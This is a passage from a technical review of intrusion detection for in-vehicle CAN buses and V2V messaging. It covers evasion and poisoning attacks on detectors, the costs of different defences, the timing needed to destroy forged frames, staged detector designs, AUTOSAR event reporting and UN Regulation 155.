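*Cloaking the Clock* (2017) shows that an intruder can imitate the physical traits by which some detectors recognise a sender. One such trait is clock skew, which a detector estimates from the arrival times of frames. An intruder can't change the crystal in an ECU, but the sender's software controls when frames are sent, so a hijacked ECU can adjust its timing to match another's skew. The paper tests this against two detectors, including the leading one at the time.

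Voltage seemed harder to copy than timing. In their Viden paper, Cho and Shin distinguish intruders by whether they know that timing and voltage can expose them. They argue that even an intruder who knows about both can't adjust the resistors on the bus without physical access. But they accept that an intruder who can change an ECU's output voltage might imitate a particular sender, perhaps when the detector's profiles are out of date.

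Later work found further weaknesses in voltage-based detectors. *Mitigating Vulnerabilities of Voltage-based Intrusion Detection Systems in Controller Area Networks* (2019) shows that the extra wires a detector needs to measure voltage connect its ECU directly to the bus, which gives an intruder who hijacks that ECU a new way to attack. The paper proposes two circuits, one based on a fuse and one on heat, that cut the ECU off. Liu and colleagues describe an attack in which two hijacked ECUs work together to corrupt the voltages a detector uses to learn a third ECU's profile.

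*Two-Point Voltage Fingerprinting* (2021) measures the voltage in two places instead of one. This makes imitation harder, presumably because a sender's position on the wire affects the two readings differently. The method had an F1 score above 99.4% on a test bench and in real vehicles, including against an intruder who copied both the identifier and the voltage of the genuine ECU. The drawback is that it needs a second measuring point. The paper claims only that the method makes evasion harder.

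### Poisoning a shared model

The voltage attack is an example of poisoning, in which an intruder corrupts what a detector learns. Poisoning is a particular risk when vehicles train a detector together, because one hijacked car can influence the model they all use.

*Clean-label Poisoning Attack and Defense Game for Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks* (Sagduyu, Erpek and colleagues, 2026) simulates a poisoning attack on a detector of hostile V2V messages. Each vehicle trains a small neural network on the VeReMi Extension dataset and combines it with its neighbours' networks. Hijacked vehicles change some of their harmless examples to resemble hostile ones but keep the label "harmless". The combined network then learns to accept hostile messages with the same features.

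The attack succeeded more often as the number of hijacked vehicles grew, but accuracy on ordinary messages hardly changed. A carmaker that checked only that accuracy before releasing a new detection model would therefore miss the attack.

As a defence, each vehicle looks for examples labelled harmless that resemble known hostile ones, and relabels or removes the most suspicious ones before training. This kept the attack's success low without reducing ordinary accuracy. But each vehicle cleans its own data, so an intruder with full control of a car could switch the cleaning off. The defence seems more useful against someone who can feed a car false messages but can't change its software.

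Sagduyu and colleagues also analyse the contest as a game. Let r be the attack's chance of success without the defence and r′ its chance with it, and let c(A) and c(D) be the costs of attacking and defending on the same scale. If an attack is worthwhile only when the defence is off, and the defence costs less than the protection it gives, neither side has a best fixed choice. At equilibrium:

probability of attack = c(D) / (r − r′)

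probability of defence = [r − c(A)] / (r − r′)

With invented values of r = 0.8, r′ = 0.1, c(A) = 0.3 and c(D) = 0.07, the intruder attacks 10% of the time and the vehicles defend 71% of the time. Halving c(D) would halve how often the intruder attacks but would not change how often the vehicles defend. Nobody has measured c(A) or c(D) for real vehicles, so the game is more useful for showing how the two sides' choices depend on each other than for predicting attacks.

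### What do the defences cost?

The most common defence is adversarial training, which adds altered attacks to the training data with the correct labels. *On the Resilience of Machine Learning-Based IDS for Automotive Networks* (Zenden, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested it on detectors for a Hyundai Sonata. Altered frames had weakened three of the four detectors. Retraining those three almost removed the effect, but one then raised slightly more false alarms and another did slightly worse on unaltered traffic.

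Longari and colleagues warn that adversarial training could make a detector unusable, because even a slight increase in the false positive rate can mean hundreds more false alarms an hour.

Zenden and colleagues also retrained and tested their detector with the same kind of manipulation. They leave open whether an intruder could adapt again to the retrained detector. Dang and colleagues retrained their detector against four kinds of manipulation, concentrating on the altered examples that were hardest to classify. This covers more kinds of manipulation, but still only known ones.

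Adversarial training adds little or no computing in the car, because it changes a network's weights but not its size. The 1.6 ms per detection that Dang and colleagues report is for their retrained network. Most of the extra work is creating the altered examples and training on them, which a carmaker can do before installing the detector.

Combining different kinds of evidence gives the intruder more to imitate. The fourth detector tested by Zenden and colleagues predicts each message from those before it, and altered frames did not fool it. The researchers had altered frames individually, so the relationships between frames still revealed the attack. However, this detector performed worst on some of the unaltered data, and an intruder who altered whole sequences might have more success against it.

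Combined detectors also take longer to run and may be easier to trigger falsely. According to Aloraini and colleagues, MTH-IDS needs 2.61 MB of memory and takes 0.509 ms to process each frame, slightly more than the half-millisecond available on a busy bus. If an alarm from any part of the detector counts, an intruder has to fool every part to stay hidden but only one to cause a false alarm.

For shared models, *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* proposes that the server leave out any update that differs too much from the majority. It does not measure the rule's effect on accuracy or computing time, and the protection fails if the intruder controls too many vehicles. The rule could also exclude uncompromised vehicles, such as the first to receive new software or to drive through a hard winter, whose updates may be unusual because their traffic has changed.

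## What is done with an alarm, and how do designs combine the three demands?

A carmaker can use an alarm to log a suspicious frame or to destroy it before any ECU acts on it. Logging leaves time for a slow, thorough detector, and a mistaken entry does almost no harm. To destroy a frame on a 500 kbit/s bus, a detector must classify it within 36 microseconds, and repeated mistakes can force a healthy ECU off the bus. Many designs therefore use a lightweight check for most traffic and a more powerful model for the rest.

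### Five responses to an alarm

| Response | Time available | Effect of a false alarm | Tolerable false alarms per car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record the event | Minutes or more | Uses a little memory | Hundreds an hour |
| Report it to the carmaker | Minutes to days | Wastes an analyst's time | Less than one a year in a large fleet |
| Warn the driver | A few seconds | Causes worry or a needless stop | Perhaps one a year |
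| Restrict a function | About 10 to 100 ms | Removes a working function, such as automatic braking | Far fewer than one a year |
| Destroy the frame | 36 microseconds at 500 kbit/s | Delays a genuine message or silences its sender | Depends on what happens when the sender tries again |

Apart from the 36 microseconds, the times and tolerances are rough estimates. The tolerance for reports comes from the earlier example of 500,000 cars, where one false alarm per car per year kept 29 analysts busy. If the same alarms went to drivers, about 1,370 people a day would get a needless warning. Donadel, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025) warn in *CANTXSec* that even a few false alarms may lead drivers to ignore alerts or take cars that have nothing wrong with them to a garage, which would damage the carmaker's reputation.

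Restricting a function can stop an intruder, but it can also help one. The Jeep's collision-prevention system switched itself off when forged frames contradicted genuine ones. This kept the car from braking on false data, but it also gave an intruder an easy way to disable the system.

A carmaker can avoid this problem by restricting what an ECU may send at all times, not just after an alarm. *CAN Disabler* (2026) describes hardware that lets ECUs with outside connections send only the messages on a list, and no more often than allowed. Malware in a car radio could then not send brake commands, but it could still put false values in the radio's own messages. An update that added a message would also need a new list.

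### A verdict in 36 microseconds

In *A Real-time Anomaly-based Intrusion Detection System for Automotive Controller Area Networks*, D'Andrada, de Araujo-Filho and Campelo calculated how quickly a detector must act to destroy a frame before receivers accept it. Receivers accept a frame 24 bits after its last data bit. Forcing an error takes six identical bits, so the detector has 18 bits in which to decide. That is 36 microseconds at 500 kbit/s and 18 microseconds at 1 Mbit/s. SecCAN, the detector inside a CAN controller, takes 36.5 microseconds and would narrowly miss even the longer deadline unless it ran at a higher clock speed.

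D'Andrada and colleagues met the deadline with an isolation forest, a set of decision trees trained only on normal traffic. Each tree repeatedly picks a payload byte and a value at random and splits the training data there. Unusual payloads tend to end up alone after only a few splits. The anomaly score is:

s = 2^(−E(h) / c)

E(h) is the average number of splits a payload passes through across all the trees, and c is the number expected given the size of the training sample. A payload scores 0.5 if E(h) equals c, and 0.71 if E(h) is half of c.

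Their FPGA runs 16 trees in parallel. Each tree has at most 14 levels and needs 20 nanoseconds per level, so a verdict takes at most 280 nanoseconds. The forest fills 91% of the chip's logic cells. It reads only the eight payload bytes, not the identifier, because the researchers wanted to avoid preprocessing the data.

### How false alarms remove genuine messages

D'Andrada and colleagues suggest two thresholds. The system would destroy a frame only if its score passed the strict one, and would do something milder if it passed only the sensitive one. They tested this on the Car-Hacking recordings but didn't publish false-positive rates. Their precision, recall and accuracy imply these approximate values:

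| Attack | Forged frames caught | Genuine frames flagged | Genuine frames flagged per second, at 2,000 frames a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random frames, sensitive threshold | 99.7% | 2.4% | 48 |
| Random frames, strict threshold | 70.4% | 0.045% | 0.9 |
| False gear | 100% | 0.35% | 7 |
| False engine speed | 100% | 1.7% | 33 |

Even the strict threshold would destroy about 3,200 genuine frames an hour, and it lets 30% of the random frames through. For false gear and engine-speed frames, the researchers found no benefit in using two thresholds.

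The sender automatically retransmits a rejected frame, so losing one frame might do little harm if the detector accepts the next attempt. A detector that reads only the payload will reject it again, because the payload is the same. Each failure adds 8 to the sender's error count, so 32 consecutive failures, starting from a count of zero, push the ECU into the bus-off state. On an otherwise idle 500 kbit/s bus, one false alarm could therefore disconnect a healthy brake controller in less than 10 ms.

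The system could let the second attempt through, which would reduce the harm of a false alarm to a delay of less than a millisecond. But an intruder's frame would also get through on the second attempt. If the system keeps destroying repeats, it needs an extremely low false-positive rate. The strict threshold's false-positive rate is roughly a million times the rate that produced one false alarm a year in the earlier example.

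D'Andrada and colleagues didn't destroy any frames in their experiment, and they call for studies of how destroying them would affect a car. *An Efficient Intrusion Prevention System for CAN* (de Araujo-Filho, Pinheiro and colleagues, 2021) develops the idea into a prevention system. According to Khandelwal and Shreejith, the system sends an error frame when the isolation forest flags a message, and false positives could make the car lose some or all of a critical function.

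### Blocking with a physical check

Donadel and colleagues think the danger of blocking genuine messages may explain why so few researchers have studied prevention on CAN. Their system, CANTXSec, replaces the learned model with a physical check. It first learns which ECU sends each identifier, then uses extra wires to detect which ECU is transmitting. For example, if a frame with the speed identifier appears on the bus while the radio is transmitting, the frame is forged.

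On a laboratory bus, CANTXSec detected every attack. It blocked all those that used whole frames but could not block attacks that inject single bits. The researchers estimate that monitoring 30% of a car's ECUs would cover most safety-critical functions, which would limit the extra wiring.

A hijacked ECU that sends false values under its own identifier would pass this check. D'Andrada and colleagues point out the same weakness in an earlier design that checked each identifier against the ECU that sent it. A learned payload model covers the attacks that the physical check misses but makes more mistakes, so a carmaker could let the physical check destroy frames and use the payload model only to record and report alarms.

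### What a staged design saves

In a staged design, a cheap check examines everything and passes a small share to a heavier model. The average cost per frame is:

average cost = cost of the cheap check + share passed on × cost of the heavy model

Suppose the check takes 0.01 ms, the heavy model takes 2 ms, and the check sends 5% of frames to the heavy model. The average processing time per frame is 0.01 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.11 ms. At 2,000 frames a second, this keeps one processor core busy 22% of the time. Running the heavy model on every frame would take four cores.

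The average describes the computing load rather than the time to detect an attack, since a suspicious frame still needs 2.01 ms plus any time in a queue. A single core can keep up only while the check sends less than about 24.5% of frames to the heavy model, so an intruder could overload that model with many borderline frames just when the car needs it. Designers have to plan for that peak or decide which frames to skip.

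Staging can also reduce false alarms. If the heavy model wrongly flags 1% of harmless frames but receives only 5% of them, the overall false-positive rate is 0.05%, assuming it does as well on these frames as on others. It will probably do worse, because frames that look odd to a lightweight check are often hard to classify.

### Attacks that never reach the heavy model

The heavy model can't detect an attack that the lightweight check accepts as normal. If the check forwards 90% of hostile frames and the heavy model detects 95% of those, the system catches 85.5% of hostile frames (0.90 × 0.95). A perfect heavy model would raise this only to 90%. If the check is a timing rule, a well-timed masquerade may never reach the heavy model, even one designed to detect masquerades. CARdea, the staged design for V2V messages, can miss attacks in the same way when its quick check finds nothing wrong.

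*CANMentor* reduces this risk by sending the cloud a random 0.5% of the windows that the car's detector classifies with at least 90% confidence. If the detector misclassified 100 windows of an attack at that confidence, there would be a 39% chance that at least one of them would be checked.

The car sends all windows below that level to the cloud. On those windows, its own detector was right only 55% to 58% of the time, compared with 96% to 97% for the cloud models. Later training the detector on the cloud models' classifications also helped. One simulated car had only two training examples of a false engine-temperature attack and caught 0.6% of the windows that contained it. After the later training, it caught between 73% and 90%, depending on which cloud model's classifications were used.

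These gains come too late to help destroy frames. Local detection, disguising the data and running the cloud model together take 31 to 38 ms, before any network delay. The researchers measured the car's share of that time on a laptop with a graphics processor, so an ECU would probably be slower.

When two detectors run side by side, as Khandelwal and Shreejith's do on one chip, one can still detect an attack that the other misses. But both use computing resources all the time, and their false alarms add up.

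### FAST-IDS: two stages for V2V messages

*FAST-IDS* (S, Hari and colleagues, 2025) is a staged detector for V2V messages that also uses pruning and quantisation to reduce computation. It reads each vehicle's position, speed, acceleration and heading. The researchers trained and tested it on simulated traffic from the VeReMi Extension data set.

The first stage checks for any abnormal traffic. One neural network compresses the input and another rebuilds it, much like an autoencoder. During training on normal messages, a third network learns to distinguish the original data from the rebuilt data, which helps improve the other two. The anomaly score gives equal weight to the mean squared error of the rebuilt data and its distance from typical traffic, adjusted for how the values normally vary together.

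The second stage takes abnormal data in windows of 20 messages and sorts it into 19 known attack types. It uses two convolutional layers to find patterns and a long short-term memory layer to follow them over time.

To compress the system, S and colleagues removed the 40% of filters with the smallest weights, briefly retrained the rest, and stored the remaining weights in fewer bits. This made the model 77.2% smaller and cut inference time by about half, but reduced performance by about 5%.

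The first stage's reported recall of 92.79% is the average of 99.67% for normal data and 85.9% for attacks, so about 14% of the attack data never reaches the second stage. The second stage has an accuracy of 97.88% but an average recall of only 78.8%. The accuracy probably treats each attack type as a separate yes-or-no question, so a window with the wrong label counts as two wrong answers and 17 right ones. If the two stages' recall figures can be multiplied, the whole system detects and correctly names about 68% of attacks.

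The false-alarm rate is even less certain. A recall of 99.67% on normal data means that 0.33% of it causes false alarms, or nearly 12,000 an hour for a receiver that gets 1,000 messages a second. But the published formulas define a score as abnormal if it falls outside the range between the 25th and 75th percentiles, and as normal if it falls within a much wider range, so some scores are both. If the percentiles come from normal traffic, half of all normal messages fall outside the narrower range by definition. There may be no single threshold that achieves both published recall figures.

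S and colleagues also tested the second stage on ten attack types left out of its training. On average, it recognised 85% of this data as unfamiliar, from 50% for delayed messages to 100% for three other types. They chose the threshold to balance performance on known and unknown attacks, so the test is weaker evidence about attacks that nobody has seen. The unfamiliar data would also have to get past the first stage to reach the second.

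FAST-IDS has a reported detection time of 0.195 seconds per vehicle on a Jetson Nano. (The paper's conclusion mistakenly gives 0.195 milliseconds.) The 0.195 seconds is an average from a test in which the Nano processed 10,000 sequences from 526 vehicles in 102.62 seconds, or about 97 sequences a second. If 100 neighbours each send ten messages a second, separate windows of 20 messages produce 50 sequences a second, which the Nano can handle. If a new window starts with every message, there are 1,000 sequences a second, about ten times what the Nano can handle. Each window also takes two seconds to fill, so FAST-IDS suits reports to an authority better than emergency reactions.

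### From the ECU to the monitoring centre

Carmakers can divide detection by location in much the same way. An ECU can run simple checks on its own bus with little delay. A gateway receives traffic from several buses, so it can compare signals across them. The carmaker's monitoring centre is slowest but can compare data from many cars. If thousands of cars raise the same alarm the morning after a software update, the update is a more likely cause than thousands of separate intrusions.

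AUTOSAR's standard software connects these levels. A detector acts as a security sensor and reports events to the manager program in its ECU. AUTOSAR defines standard event types, and suppliers can add custom ones, which an anomaly detector would probably need. Events that pass the manager's filters become "qualified" events. The manager can save these in a security event memory and can also send them to a separate program, the AUTOSAR reporter, which collects qualified events from several managers and can forward them to the monitoring centre.

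The filters described earlier merge alarms or wait until there are enough of them. AUTOSAR's *Specification of Intrusion Detection System Manager* (2021) also includes a filter that forwards only every nth event. With n set to 20, a car with 7,200 false alarms an hour would send 360 reports an hour, but a single real alarm would have only a 5% chance of being forwarded. This filter is therefore much better suited to tracking how common an event is than to catching a rare attack.

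These components handle alarms after detection, so they don't make a poor detector more accurate. An ECU that needs to react within milliseconds can't wait for the reporter or the monitoring centre.

### What the regulations require

*UN Regulation No. 155* (United Nations Economic Commission for Europe, 2025) sets cybersecurity rules that a new vehicle type must meet for approval in countries that apply the regulation. The approval authority must check that the carmaker has taken measures to "detect and respond to possible cyber security attacks" and to log data that helps detect and analyse them.

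The carmaker also needs a management system that covers a vehicle type from development until the last car is off the road. Monitoring must be continual and include cars already sold. The carmaker must be able to detect attacks from vehicle data and logs while respecting drivers' privacy, particularly with regard to consent. If a threat needs a response, the carmaker must deal with it "within a reasonable timeframe".

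These provisions set no maximum latency or false-alarm rate, and they don't require anomaly detection. The "reasonable timeframe" applies to the carmaker's response to a threat, such as issuing a software update, not to the time a detector takes to classify a frame. A carmaker could therefore comply with a detector that is too slow to stop an attack in progress.

Approval authorities have some room to be stricter. UNECE requires them to use a secure database to tell one another which minimum performance levels they have adopted. The Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating* describes the British approach as a risk-based audit, in which carmakers submit their management systems and the agency interviews the people involved. In such an audit, the agency can ask how a carmaker chose its false-alarm limit without setting the limit itself.

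ISO/SAE 21434, an international standard for cybersecurity engineering in road vehicles, requires companies to organise processes for monitoring and incident response. It doesn't prescribe particular technologies, so each company must decide the latency and false-alarm limits for its detector.

### Alarms in service

Donadel and colleagues say that no effective prevention system is in large-scale use on CAN. They blame the difficulty of handling occasional false positives, the delay that authentication adds, and the secrecy that makes it hard for outsiders to change ECU software.

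Reporting alarms seems to be more common than blocking messages in commercial products, judging by the PlaxidityX sales material discussed earlier. Its cost estimate for false alarms covers analysts' time, mobile data and cloud storage, which are costs of sending alarms to a monitoring centre. If the products often blocked messages, the estimate would probably also include accidents or lost functions, but it doesn't. This evidence is indirect and comes from a company with a product to sell. It also doesn't show how often an analyst's investigation leads to a warning, a software update or no action.
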